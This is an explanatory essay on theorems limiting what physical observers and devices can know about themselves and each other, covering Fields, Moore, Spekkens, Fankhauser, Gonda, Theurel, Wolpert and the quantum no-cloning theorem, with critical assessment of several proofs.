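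To interpret the bits at the boundary, *S* needs a standard of comparison, just as measuring a length requires a metre stick. This standard must itself be physical. Physicists call it a *quantum reference frame*, and here it works like a built-in measuring device that reads and interprets some of the boundary bits. If the device, *Q*, is a weighted binary decision tree that reads *m* bits, the number of two-valued parts needed to build it, *M*, grows roughly as *m*² log₂ *m*. A device that reads 8 bits would need about 192 parts.

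The theorem has four clauses.

1. *S* cannot use *Q* to determine *Q*'s own size, the number of bits *Q* reads or its complete input-output function (the output it gives for every possible input).
2. *S* cannot use *Q* to determine these things about any other such device in *S*.
3. *S* cannot use *Q* to determine the size or input-output function of a device in any other system, however that system is related to *S*.
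4. If *S* consists of two components, neither can use its own device to determine the size or input-output function of a device in the other.

The paper draws three corollaries. One component cannot deliberately turn another component's device into a chosen new one. It also cannot detect the changes of context that make the other component switch devices. Finally, every model a system builds will fail to predict some input the system could receive, even with an added supervising layer.

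### The counting step

The proof of the first clause starts from the fact that *Q* has more parts (*M*) than the number of bits it reads (*m*). Fields and his co-authors infer that *Q* lacks "access to sufficient bits to count its own degrees of freedom". They then argue that if *Q* cannot determine its size, it cannot determine its architecture, the number of bits it reads, or its complete function.

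This inference fails because a number can be much shorter than a list of the things counted. In binary, 192 is 11000000, which fits into the 8 bits the device reads. By the same formula, a device that reads 1,000 bits would have about ten million parts, a number that can be written in 24 bits. Svozil makes the same point about self-description: an object's name can fit inside the object. The count does show that *m* bits cannot display the separate states of all *M* parts at once, but *S* could examine the parts one after another and keep a tally elsewhere in its memory.

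A better argument is that *Q* has to find out the number as well as store it, and it cannot examine its own parts because they lie behind the boundary. This argument concerns access, though, and would work just as well if *Q* had fewer parts than the number of bits it reads.

The access argument comes from Moore. Fields and his co-authors acknowledge that, for classical systems, their theorem follows from another of Moore's results, that no finite series of input-output tests can determine the function of a black box. Here the experimenter does not know how the box works. Suppose it has shown 0 after each of a million button presses. It might be built to show 0 forever, or it might count the presses and show 1 after the next one.

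This difficulty disappears if the experimenter knows from the box's design that it has at most *n* states, and if she can return it to its starting state whenever she likes. Any two such boxes that behave differently must differ within 2*n* − 1 presses, so she can determine the function by trying every sequence of that length. But no finite series of tests can establish the limit *n*, so she has to learn it from someone who knows how the box was made.

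### Being told one's own design

The 2024 theorem allows a system to have a model of itself. For example, a manufacturer can store a machine's full design in the machine's own memory. The theorem rules out only the system building or testing such a model through observation. This fits Svozil's point that a system may have to get its own description from outside. Svozil also cites E. M. Gold's theorem that for every mechanical learner there is some computable rule it never infers from examples. This limit applies to outside observers too.

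Fields and his co-authors reply that knowing the design is not always enough, citing Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text what function the program computes. But the theorem applies to procedures that must work for all programs, including those with unlimited memory, and *S* is finite. If *Q* reads 8 bits and keeps no memory of earlier inputs, its complete function is a table with 256 rows, which a system that knows *Q*'s wiring can fill in. For a device that reads 1,000 bits, the table would be far too large to store, although the wiring would still determine every row.

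The theorem's secure part concerns a system whose only knowledge of its own design comes through a fixed interface. Such a system cannot prove that its model of itself is complete. It can discover that the model is wrong, so the claim that it cannot test the model at all is too strong. For example, a single 1 on the display refutes the hypothesis that a box always shows 0. But tests alone cannot rule out a hidden circuit that has never affected anything. An outside engineer with the same access has the same problem. The paper concludes that "self" models are really "other" models, since in each case one component models another.

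One of the paper's examples is an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. A separate controller switches the network between training, which changes the connections, and ordinary processing, which does not. The paper claims that the network cannot represent which mode it is in, and that sending it the controller's signal would not help because the signal would be constant within each mode. This argument assumes that the units process inputs only outside training. In practice, they also process inputs during training, so a signal that is 1 in training and 0 afterwards would reach them in both modes, and they could respond to the difference.

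### How much of endophysics has anyone proved?

Rössler wrote in *Introduction to the Symposium* that "relevant endophysics is still largely unknown". His derivation of the Schrödinger equation depends on a particular model world with a particular kind of observer. Even if every step is correct, someone would still have to show that we are observers of that kind. Rössler makes this harder by arguing that even written records would not correct the observer's false impression. He does not entirely rule out experiments that could get past that impression, but an inhabitant of his model world would have little evidence to check the theory with.

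Primas (1994), in *Endo- and exo-theories of matter*, uses "endophysics" in nearly the reverse of Rössler's sense. He applies it to the universal laws of a quantum world considered apart from any experiment, and assigns experiments to exophysics.

Defenders value the distinction for what it clarifies. Atmanspacher (1998), in *Exophysics, Endophysics, and Beyond*, uses it to separate two ideas of reality in quantum theory: the local reality of common sense, and a holistic reality in which distant things are not fully separate. *Constructive Complexity and Artificial Reality* credits Rössler with extending to physics, chemistry and biology the internal viewpoint that Kurt Gödel had introduced in logic. Svozil makes a stronger case by arguing that the distinction has "concrete, formalizable consequences", and he can cite the clocks in the grid and computational complementarity as examples.

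Those results are sound, but they do not support the rest of the programme. Svozil reports that research on Moore's machines separated from its origins in physics and became a branch of algebra. Endophysics adds the claim that we are in the same position as Moore's experimenter. This claim is plausible for a single electron in an unknown state, which we can neither open nor copy. It is much less plausible for a computer reading its own memory, because its designers gave it access to every cell.

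## How measuring disturbs the measurer, even in a deterministic classical world

Even an observer with access to every part of a system must interact with each part to read it, and the interaction affects both the observer and the part. Moore's machines lost information because their rules merged different states. Fankhauser and colleagues study a deterministic world whose laws never merge states. They prove that an observer made of ordinary particles still cannot find out everything about another particle, because the observer does not know its own starting state.

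### Phase space and the Poisson bracket

The state of a particle moving along a line consists of its position *q* and its momentum *p*, which is its mass times its velocity. These two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane called the particle's *phase space*. The state of two particles consists of four numbers, so their phase space has four dimensions, and the phase space of *n* particles has 2*n*.

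The *Poisson bracket* {*A*, *B*} shows whether two quantities interfere with each other. In the standard theory, which Theurel (2021), in *Measurement, information, and disturbance in Hamiltonian mechanics*, summarises, {*A*, *B*} is the rate at which *A* would change if *B* were the system's energy. For one particle, the formula is

{*A*, *B*} = (∂*A*/∂*q*)(∂*B*/∂*p*) − (∂*A*/∂*p*)(∂*B*/∂*q*),

and for several particles one adds up a term like this for each. Sums of positions and momenta need no calculus. For a single particle, {*q*, *p*} = 1 and {*p*, *q*} = −1. The bracket of any quantity with itself is 0, as is the bracket of two quantities that belong to different particles. Brackets of sums multiply out like ordinary products.

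Two quantities are *compatible* if their bracket is 0. The position and momentum of one particle are incompatible. The separation of two particles and their total momentum are compatible, because {*q*₁ − *q*₂, *p*₁ + *p*₂} = 1 − 1 = 0.

In the toy theory, an interaction can change positions and momenta in any way that is linear and preserves all the brackets. Every such change is reversible. Free particles and particles joined by ideal springs evolve through changes of this kind.

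An observer in this world is one or more of the particles. Its position stores its knowledge, just as a needle's position shows a gauge's reading. Before a measurement, the observer's position has a known value, such as 0, but its momentum could be anything.

### One measurement in numbers

Let *q* and *p* be the object's position and momentum, and *Q* and *P* the observer's. To measure the object's position, the observer needs an interaction that adds *q* to *Q*. The interaction that Fankhauser and colleagues use also subtracts *P* from *p*.

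| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position *q* | 3 | 3 |
| Object's momentum *p* | 10 | 6 |
| Observer's position *Q* | 0 | 3 |
| Observer's momentum *P* | 4 | 4 |

The observer's position is now 3, which correctly records the object's position, but the object's momentum has dropped by 4. If the observer's momentum had been 9, the reading would still be 3 and the object's momentum would have dropped to 1.

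No design can avoid the disturbance. The observer's new position, *Q* + *q*, and the object's new momentum belong to different particles, so their Poisson bracket must be 0. If the object kept its old momentum, the bracket would be {*Q* + *q*, *p*} = 1, which classical mechanics does not allow. Shifting the object's momentum to *p* − *P* makes the bracket {*Q* + *q*, *p* − *P*} = 1 − 1 = 0. *Measurement theory in classical mechanics* (2019) describes this kind of exchange as mutual, with the device registering the target's position while the target registers the device's momentum.

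Fankhauser and colleagues argue that classical measurements can be as precise and as gentle as one likes only if one knows the instrument's initial momentum, a condition physicists often leave out. An observer that knew its momentum was 4 could allow for the drop.

### Measuring one's own momentum first

An observer made of two particles could use one to measure the object's momentum and the other to measure its position. Suppose both particles start at position 0, the first with momentum 4 and the second with momentum 1. The object again starts at position 3 with momentum 10.

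1. The first particle measures the object's momentum, so its position becomes 10. In return, its own momentum of 4 shifts the object's position from 3 to 7.
2. The second particle measures the object's position, so its position becomes 7. In return, its own momentum of 1 reduces the object's momentum from 10 to 9.

The observer has recorded a momentum of 10 and a position of 7, which is a complete and correct record of the object's state between the two steps. But the object had position 3 before the first step and has momentum 9 after the second, so the record matches neither the state the observer set out to measure nor the present one.

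The observer could correct for the first disturbance if it knew the first particle's momentum. It could measure that momentum before anything else happens, using a third particle with position 0 and momentum 6. The third particle then moves to position 4, correctly recording the first particle's momentum, but its own momentum shifts the first particle's position from 0 to 6.

When the first particle then measures the object's momentum, it ends at 16 instead of 10. The observer can work out that the object's original position was 7 − 4 = 3. But it can no longer work out the original momentum, because it does not know that 6 of the 16 came from the third particle. A fourth particle could measure the first particle's position of 6 in time, but this would change the first particle's momentum, making the recorded value of 4 out of date. Each new instrument brings another unknown momentum, so the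 regress never ends.

### The theorem and Spekkens's principle

The main theorem of Fankhauser and colleagues covers all such chains, since any number of instruments together count as one larger observer. Such an observer can learn the values that a set of the object's quantities had before the measurement if and only if every pair of those quantities is compatible. For an object made of *n* particles, that allows at most *n* independent quantities out of 2*n*.

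To see why, consider two readings that the observer can use. Neither may depend on the observer's unknown starting momenta, so each is the sum of a quantity of the object, *Z*, and some combination of the observer's starting positions, *K*. The bracket of the two readings is

{*Z*₁ + *K*₁, *Z*₂ + *K*₂} = {*Z*₁, *Z*₂} + {*K*₁, *K*₂}.

The left side is 0 because the readings depend only on the observer's final positions, which are compatible. The last term is 0 because the starting positions are compatible too. So {*Z*₁, *Z*₂} = 0. Conversely, an observer can measure any set of compatible quantities by using one particle for each, with an interaction like the one in the table.

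The theorem allows much copying. If a machine stored its bits in the positions of particles, another part of the machine could copy every bit without changing it. The copying would disturb the particles' momenta, which hold no bits.

The theorem reproduces a rule that physicists had previously only assumed. Spekkens (2004), in *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*, built a toy theory on the *knowledge-balance principle*, which says that when an observer knows as much as possible about a system, the amount they know equals the amount they don't know. Spekkens measures knowledge by counting the yes-or-no questions needed to identify the system's state. The simplest system has four possible states, so identifying its state takes two questions, and an observer can know only one of the two answers.

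The four states could be the combinations of a position and a momentum, each either 0 or 1. An observer may know the position, the momentum, or whether the two are equal, but only one of these. Each has two possible answers, giving six states of maximal knowledge, which Spekkens matches to six states of a qubit. The theory reproduces many quantum effects, including interference and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. It does not reproduce the correlations between distant quantum particles that no theory of local, pre-existing properties can explain.

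*Is the quantum state real?* (2014) notes that Spekkens assumed the principle rather than deriving it, and suggests that it could arise from a lack of fine control over the system. In the theory of Fankhauser and colleagues, it arises from something similar. Their observers can learn exactly the sets of quantities that a version of Spekkens's theory for particles allows.

### Does the observer need to know where it started?

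The derivation assumes that the observer knows its starting position. Fankhauser and colleagues originally justified this by saying that the observer has direct access to its position, so it can choose to measure only when the position has the right value. In their sequel of August 2026, Gonda and colleagues withdraw this argument because the position may rarely have the right value and, more seriously, because the theory's laws may not allow the observer to make its interaction depend on its position in this way.

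Under the rule "measure if *Q* is 0, otherwise do nothing", the measurement in the table turns the "before" state into the "after" state. But an observer that started in the "after" state would do nothing and stay there. Two different states would lead to the same one, which no reversible law allows. Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022), in *Toys can't play*, reached a similar conclusion about Spekkens's theory.

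The sequel therefore treats starting information as a separate assumption, and varies it along with two others.

- **Starting information.** The observer may know nothing about the initial state of its instrument, or half of it (the positions, for example), or all of it.
- **Record.** The part of the observer's final state that counts as its record may be nothing, half of that state (again, the positions), or the whole state.
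- **Learning.** The observer may want to know the object's state before the measurement, its state afterwards, or something that holds at both times. In the last case the measurement must be *repeatable*, so that a second observer who makes the same measurement straight afterwards gets the same result.

This gives 27 cases. In nine of them the record is empty, so the observer learns nothing. The table shows how much an observer can learn in the other 18. In the table, "half" means any compatible set of quantities.

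| Starting information | Record | State before | State after | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| None | Whole state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Whole state | Everything | Everything | **Half** |
| Complete | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Complete | Whole state | Everything | Everything | Everything |

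The past is generally easier to learn about than the future. In the second row, for example, the observer can use the state-swapping interaction to learn the object's earlier state but not its new one.

### A complete record still leaves a limit

The entry in bold is the sequel's most important result. In 2024, the group expected an observer with direct access to its whole state to escape the limit. The two-particle observer shows how far this is true. After both steps, its particles have positions 10 and 7 and momenta 4 and 1. If the momenta also count as part of the record, the observer can subtract 4 from 7 to get the object's original position, and 1 from 10 to get its present momentum. It therefore knows that the object went from position 3 and momentum 10 to position 7 and momentum 9.

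But the measurement is not repeatable, because a second observer would find position 7 and momentum 9. The first observer cannot put the object back either. The interaction that moves the object from 7 back to 3 also subtracts the object's momentum, now 9, from the first particle's position. That position falls from 10 to 1, which erases the record of the object's original momentum.

The general proof resembles the earlier one. A repeatable measurement of a quantity *Z*₁ must preserve it in the object, except perhaps for a shift that depends only on what the observer knew at the start. The observer's reading of another quantity, *Z*₂, can likewise depend only on *Z*₂ and starting information. The bracket of the preserved quantity with the reading is 0 because one belongs to the object and the other to the observer. The known starting quantities are compatible with one another and contribute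 nothing to this bracket, so {*Z*₁, *Z*₂} = 0. This holds however much of the observer's state counts as its record, so a fuller record does not help.

Complete starting information helps. If the observer knew in advance that its particles had momenta 4 and 1, it could interpret its two positions correctly and then push the object back by known amounts. But it would still need two particles to record the full state of one. If only its positions count as a record, it can record the complete state of a smaller object but cannot record its own.

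In the repeatable column, the result depends only on the starting information and matches it, whether that is none, half or complete. The 2024 theorem therefore derives Spekkens's principle by assuming something much like it about the instruments. The theorem still shows that ignorance about instruments spreads to everything they measure, but it does not explain why the observer should be ignorant of exactly half of its own state.

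### Where starting information comes from

No process in the toy theory can turn an unknown starting state into a better-known one, so the information must come from outside the theory. Gonda and colleagues suggest that it might come from the orderly early state of the universe or from a reliable supply of low-energy states, such as sunlight. What the observer learns is then correct only if its assumption about the starting state is correct.

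Theurel deals with the same problem by cooling the instrument. Preparing it by measurement would be circular, since that would require another prepared instrument. Instead, one can trap the pointer in a small region and let it settle at a low temperature, which has a thermodynamic price of its own. Some random motion remains, and it limits the measurement:

(imprecision) × (disturbance) ≥ *k*T/Ω,

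where *k*T is again Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, and Ω is 2π times the pointer's frequency of oscillation in the trap. The limit would vanish only at absolute zero, which no one can reach. For a pointer at room temperature that oscillates a million times a second, it is about 12 million times the corresponding quantum limit.

This bound concerns a single measurement. In *The limits of knowledge in classical physics resemble the quantum uncertainty relation*, Theurel (2025) asks whether a long series of measurements could get around it. Theurel proves that when an observer continuously monitors a particle's position and momentum, the product of the two uncertainties cannot fall from a high value to below *k*T/Ω. The claim that this holds for every series of measurements remains a conjecture. Classical mechanics allows an observer to start with exact knowledge, but the observer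 loses information if it then monitors the particle in this way.

### What the model leaves out

Wolpert's limits on inference hold under any laws of physics, but the limit in the toy theory depends on that theory's laws, which are linear and so exclude most real forces, such as the gravity between two planets. Gonda and colleagues point out that linear laws also describe how small deviations develop in a more complicated system, so the results may apply there approximately. Theurel's bound on a single measurement doesn't require linear laws, because it applies to any smooth function of position and momentum.

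The toy theory also does not describe how an observer selects the interaction that produces its record, or what the observer does with that record. Gonda and colleagues consider only one observer at a time, so they do not establish what several observers could learn by comparing their records.

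## Wolpert's proof that no device can infer everything, including itself

In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can calculate without limit. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and that the future would be as plain as the past. Philosophers call this intellect *Laplace's demon*. Laplace's description does not specify whether the demon is part of the world it predicts.

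The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a demon inside the world would fail even if the world were deterministic. He replaced the demon with a physical calculating machine and argued that it could not fully predict itself, partly because it would need a description of its present state, and taking in that description would change the state. Takacs traces Popper's argument to Kurt Gödel's work on mathematical statements that a formal system cannot prove. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) reports Popper's related claim that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it.

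Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, reaches a similar conclusion but considers the earlier arguments too informal and partly wrong. For example, Donald MacKay claimed that a prediction about a person cannot allow for the effect of that person hearing it. Wolpert replies that control engineers have methods for this kind of problem. A traffic service could forecast that a road will take 30 minutes once drivers have heard the forecast. Wolpert's own proof does not depend on the predictor's speed, how measurements disturb what they measure, or any particular laws of physics.

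### Histories, setups and conclusions

A *history* is everything that happens in a universe, from beginning to end, so it includes every instrument, every scientist and every thought the scientists have. Wolpert starts with the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. An *inference device* consists of two functions on this set.

- The *setup function*, *X*, gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer.
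- The *conclusion function*, *Y*, gives the device's answer in each history, which is either yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Suppose the device has to find out a quantity Γ with at least two possible values, such as whether the sky is cloudy or clear at noon. A *probe* is a yes-or-no question about whether Γ has a particular value, such as "Is the sky cloudy at noon?" The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every probe, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer. In symbols, for every value γ there must be a setup *x* such that, in all histories with *X* = *x*, the answer *Y* is yes exactly when Γ = γ.

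In this example there are four possible histories, and the device infers the state of the sky.

| History | Question in the setup | Sky at noon | Device's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it cloudy? | Cloudy | Yes |
| 2 | Is it cloudy? | Clear | No |
| 3 | Is it clear? | Cloudy | No |
| 4 | Is it clear? | Clear | Yes |

The table does not include the time at which the device answers. If a scientist chooses the question at eleven, looks at the sky at noon and answers at one, the device is observing. If a computer receives the question and some weather data at ten and answers at eleven, it is predicting. If someone chooses the question the next day and looks up the answer in a diary, the device is remembering. Because the definition of weak inference does not include times, anything Wolpert proves about it applies to all three.

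### Why a device cannot infer its own answer

Γ can also be the device's own answer, which gives two probes: "Is the device's answer yes?" and "Is the device's answer no?" The device answers the first correctly in any setup, because its answer is yes exactly when its answer is yes. It can't answer the second correctly in any setup, because its answer would have to be yes exactly when its answer is no.

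| History | Device's answer | Correct reply to "Is the device's answer no?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |

The two columns differ in every row, as they would in any such table. Every setup occurs in at least one history, and the device's answer is wrong in that history. So no setup works, and no device weakly infers its own answer.

The machine that falsified its own forecast needed an inverter wired to its output. Wolpert's proof needs no inverter because the reversal is in the question, which doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose a computer in a deterministic world gives its answer at eleven. Take every state of the universe in which that answer is yes, and work out the set of states they become by noon. We can ask the computer, "Will the universe be outside this set of states at noon?" If the laws never turn two different states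 into the same one, the correct reply is yes exactly when the computer answers no.

Wolpert points out that putting the correct answer into the computer's program would not help, because whatever the computer finally displays is still wrong. More time or computing power would not help either. A team of Laplace's demons, each able to infer what another cannot, would still be limited even with an overseer to choose among them. The whole team counts as one device, and it cannot infer the answer that it gives as a whole.

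### Two devices that try to infer each other

Another device may be able to infer the answer that the first one cannot. But Wolpert proves that at most one of two devices can infer the other's answer if the devices are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

1. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she has a setup that is right for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?" In that setup, her answer always equals his.
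2. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, he has a setup that is right for the question "Is Alice's answer no?" In that setup, his answer is always the opposite of hers.
3. Since the setups can occur in any combination, some history contains both of these. In that history the two answers would have to be equal and opposite, which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has one purple and one yellow particle at each location. Each location represents a possible history, and each particle's spin points up or down. The "purple device" has the row as its setup and the purple particle's spin as its answer, with up meaning yes. The "yellow device" has the column as its setup and the yellow particle's spin as its answer. The grid below has two rows and two columns.

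| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

In row 1 the spins always match, so the purple device correctly answers "Is yellow up?" In row 2 they are always opposite, so it correctly answers "Is yellow down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow device's answer.

To infer the purple device's answer, the yellow device would need one column where the spins always match and another where they are always opposite. But every column crosses both rows and so contains one match and one mismatch. A larger grid has the same problem, because a row of mismatches must cross a column of matches.

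There are seven ways to divide these four locations into two groups, and so seven yes-or-no quantities that a device might infer. Each device infers exactly one of them. The purple device infers the yellow spin, and the yellow device infers the row. The yellow device can therefore infer the purple device's setup but not its conclusion.

This theorem holds only if the devices are distinguishable, meaning that their switches can be set freely at the same time. If Alice and Bob share a single switch, and their answers always match in one position and always differ in the other, each can infer the other's answer. With three devices, a circle of inference is possible even if every pair is distinguishable. Suppose Alice's switch sets whether her answer matches or opposes Bob's, Bob's switch does the same with Carol's answer, and Carol's does the same with Alice's. If every possible history has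 either none or two of the switches set to "oppose", any two people can set their switches freely, yet Alice infers Bob, Bob infers Carol and Carol infers Alice. Wolpert proves that such a circle is impossible if all three switches can be set freely at once.

One machine at two different times also counts as two devices. Suppose a computer can use a log on Tuesday to infer the answer it gave on Monday. If every Monday setup can occur with every Tuesday setup, the computer cannot also infer on Monday the answer it will give on Tuesday.

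### Emulating another device

Weak inference can hold even if Alice is right about Bob's answer only when his device happens to have a convenient setup. *Strong inference* requires that, for each setup of Bob's device and each of the two questions about his answer, Alice has a setup that puts Bob's device into that setup and makes her own answer correct. This resembles a computer that can run another computer's program on any input. The definition still applies if Alice only finds out Bob's setup and does not control it, because we can treat his setup as part of hers.

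No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose Alice and Bob could.

1. Pick any setup of Alice's and call it *a*. Bob has a setup *b* that forces Alice into *a* and makes his answer the opposite of hers.
2. Alice has a setup that forces Bob into *b* and makes her answer equal to his.
3. When Alice uses that setup, Bob is in *b*, so their answers are both equal and opposite.

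Strong inference also requires Alice's device to have at least twice as many setups as Bob's. For each of his setups, she needs one that makes her answer match his and a different one that makes it differ. A finite device therefore cannot strongly infer an exact copy of itself, although Wolpert shows that it can weakly infer one.

Wolpert calls a device *universal* if it strongly infers every other device, and weakly infers every quantity, in a given collection. A collection can have at most one universal device, because two would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible. He jokingly calls this result, together with the theorem about distinguishable devices, a "monotheism theorem". The same machine at a later time counts as a different device, so a machine can be universal at one moment at most.

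The theorem does not show that any universal device exists. If the collection includes every quantity, no universal device exists, because no device can infer its own answer. Even a universal device may be able to infer the other devices' answers only one at a time, not all together.

### Self-awareness and knowledge

An ordinary inference device need not contain any record of its question, which might exist only in the mind of the scientist using it. Wolpert therefore defines a *self-aware* device (the term does not imply consciousness), which has a third function that specifies its question in each history. Each question must be able to occur with either answer.

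A self-aware device with a finite list of questions cannot even ask everything about its own question and answer. If it has three questions, each with two possible answers, there are six combinations of question and answer. Asking about each combination would take six questions, but the device has only three. The same count shows that no two finite self-aware devices can each ask everything about the other's question and answer.

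This proof uses counting, with no reversal, but it also requires a separate question about each combination. Three yes-or-no questions can tell six combinations apart because they have eight possible patterns of answers. The result limits a particular way of asking, and a finite device could still have enough room to store its question and answer.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) extends the framework from inference to knowledge. Weak inference is not enough for knowledge, because a device can infer the colour of the sky while answering no every time it is asked whether the sky is a particular colour. Wolpert says that a device *physically knows* that the sky is blue, over some set of histories, if it infers the sky's colour across all histories and, within the set, answers yes when asked about blue and no when asked about any other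 colour. Each of these questions must come up in at least one history in the set.

Under some standard definitions of knowledge, a rock on the moon could count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the sunlight. Wolpert's definition excludes the rock because it cannot answer questions. His definition also avoids *logical omniscience*, which many theories imply and which means that anyone who knows a fact knows everything that follows from it. For example, someone who hears the product of two huge prime numbers would automatically know the primes. Wolpert's counterexample is a thermometer that tests whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees. It can know that the temperature is ten degrees but cannot tell whether it is above freezing, because it outputs "no" at both five degrees and minus five.

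Physical knowledge includes weak inference, so the earlier limits on weak inference also apply to physical knowledge. Every device has some quantity whose value is never part of its physical knowledge, and at least one of any two distinguishable devices never has physical knowledge of the other's answer.

Wolpert also claims that a device that knows something knows that it knows it, but the proof fails. In the sky example, the device knows over the two cloudy histories that the sky is cloudy. Wolpert defines the event "the device knows this" as all the histories in which the device has either of the relevant setups, which here means all four histories. To know this event, the device would need a setup in which it always answers yes, but it has no such setup.

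### When answers need only be probably right

Real instruments make mistakes, so Wolpert also considers how accurate devices can be when each history has a probability. A device's score on a probe is the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one, using the best setup for that probe. The device's *accuracy* is its average score over all probes. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and one that guesses by coin toss has an accuracy of 0.

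A device's accuracy about its own answer is exactly 0, whatever the probabilities are, because it scores 1 on "Is the device's answer yes?" and −1 on "Is the device's answer no?"

The limit on two devices is much less robust. Wolpert shows that two distinguishable devices can both come arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a switch with the positions "same" and "opposite". Their answers always match when both switches are at "same", which happens 94% of the time. Their answers always differ in the other three combinations, each of which occurs 2% of the time. When Alice's switch is at "same", her answer matches Bob's in 94 cases out of 96, for a score of about 0.96. When it is at "opposite", her score is 1. Her accuracy is therefore about 0.98, and so is Bob's. The combinations that cause the contradiction still occur, but too rarely to lower the accuracy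 much.

A stronger limit returns if the switches are statistically independent, so that the position of one gives no information about the other. If each switch also spends half its time in each position, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Wolpert compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also concerns a product, but his framework lacks the measure of distance needed to state that principle.

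The formulas in Wolpert's proof give a tighter limit for this case. The two accuracies add up to at most 1, so if Alice is always right about Bob, Bob can do no better than chance about Alice. For example, if all four locations in the two-by-two grid are equally likely, the purple device has an accuracy of 1 and the yellow device has an accuracy of 0.

### How much do the theorems rule out?

Wolpert describes the proofs of the basic limits on single devices and pairs of devices as "almost trivial" and says they are interesting for what they imply about reality and knowledge. The proofs show that no general-purpose device for observing, predicting or recording can be infallible.

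Scott Aaronson says in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that it always seemed obvious to him that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. He doubts that Laplace would have disagreed, but he considers it useful to spell out the assumptions behind such an idea and work out their consequences.

That seems fair for a single device. The quantity that a weather computer cannot infer is built from the computer's own answer, so the proof is no reason to doubt its forecasts of rain. Wolpert agrees that the limits often don't matter in practice, because we usually care about particular quantities rather than every quantity one could define. The theorem about two devices is less obvious and has broader implications, because it concerns what one device can find out about another.

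The physicist Philippe Binder suggests in Scientific American that researchers looking for unified laws of physics can hope only for a "theory of almost everything", but this doesn't follow if the theory is meant to contain only the laws. The possible histories in Wolpert's proof all obey the laws already, and the proof concerns facts about which history is the actual one, so a device that fails to infer its own answer might still know every law.

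Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some device can infer it, as long as there are at least three possible histories. However, the device in the proof can succeed by answering no in nearly every history. For the question "Is the sky green?", it can answer no correctly if its setup for that question never occurs when the sky is green. This weak definition of inference limits what the positive results show, but it strengthens the impossibility results, which also hold under any stricter definition.

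The weak definition also affects whether a device can infer its own complete state. Suppose we give the sky device two more setups, A and B, in which it always answers no. The device can now correctly answer "Is this the actual history?" for any complete history. It uses setup B if the history in question has setup A, and setup A otherwise. The actual setup then always differs from the one in that history, so "no" is correct. The device therefore weakly infers the complete history of its universe, including everything about itself, even though it still cannot infer its own answer.

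Wolpert mentions a stricter requirement that closes this loophole. A device would also have to answer questions about groups of values, such as "Is the actual history one of these?" One such group contains every history in which the device answers no. Asking about that group means asking the device whether its answer is no, which it cannot answer correctly. Under this requirement, no device can infer its own complete state, even if it makes up the entire universe, a case in which Breuer's theorem sets no limit.

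## Why an unknown quantum state cannot be copied into a record

Wolpert's limits hold whatever the laws of physics are. Quantum theory adds another limit, the *no-cloning theorem*, by which no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published it in 1982.

Both papers answered Nick Herbert's proposal for sending signals faster than light. He wanted to use a laser to make many copies of one photon from an entangled pair. Measuring the copies would then immediately reveal which measurement someone had made on the distant partner. Asher Peres, who refereed Herbert's paper, recommended publication although he knew it was wrong, because he expected the search for the error to be fruitful. The other referee, Giancarlo Ghirardi, recommended rejection. In *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*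 (2013), he recalls that his report already contained the no-cloning argument. In *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (2017), Ortigoso identified an even earlier proof, which James Park had published in 1970 in the journal that later printed Herbert's paper.

### The proof

Suppose a device can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit that starts in |0⟩. It turns |0⟩|0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum evolution is *linear*, which means that a superposition of inputs leads to the same superposition of the outputs. If the original is in the state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, the device must therefore produce

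*a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩.

Two copies of the original would instead be

(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩) = *a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩.

These match only if *a* or *b* is zero, so a device that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ fails on every superposition of them.

The device turns the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into an entangled pair, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring both qubits for 0 or 1 always gives matching results, whereas two real copies of |+⟩ would match only half the time. The attempt also damages the original. A test for |+⟩ was certain to succeed before the attempt, but afterwards it succeeds half the time on either qubit.

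### Which states a device can copy

Another proof shows the exact limit on copying. It uses the *overlap* of two quantum states, which is a number from 0 to 1. The overlap is 0 if a measurement can tell the states apart with certainty, and 1 if they are the same state. The overlap of |0⟩ and |+⟩ is about 0.71.

Unitary evolution never changes the overlap between two states. The states |0⟩ and |+⟩ have an overlap of about 0.71, but two copies of |0⟩ and two copies of |+⟩ have an overlap of 0.71², or 0.5. Copying would therefore make the states easier to tell apart, which unitary evolution cannot do. Any trace left in the copying machine could only lower the overlap further. Since copying squares the overlap, and only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, one device can copy two different states only if their overlap is 0, which means they are perfectly distinguishable.

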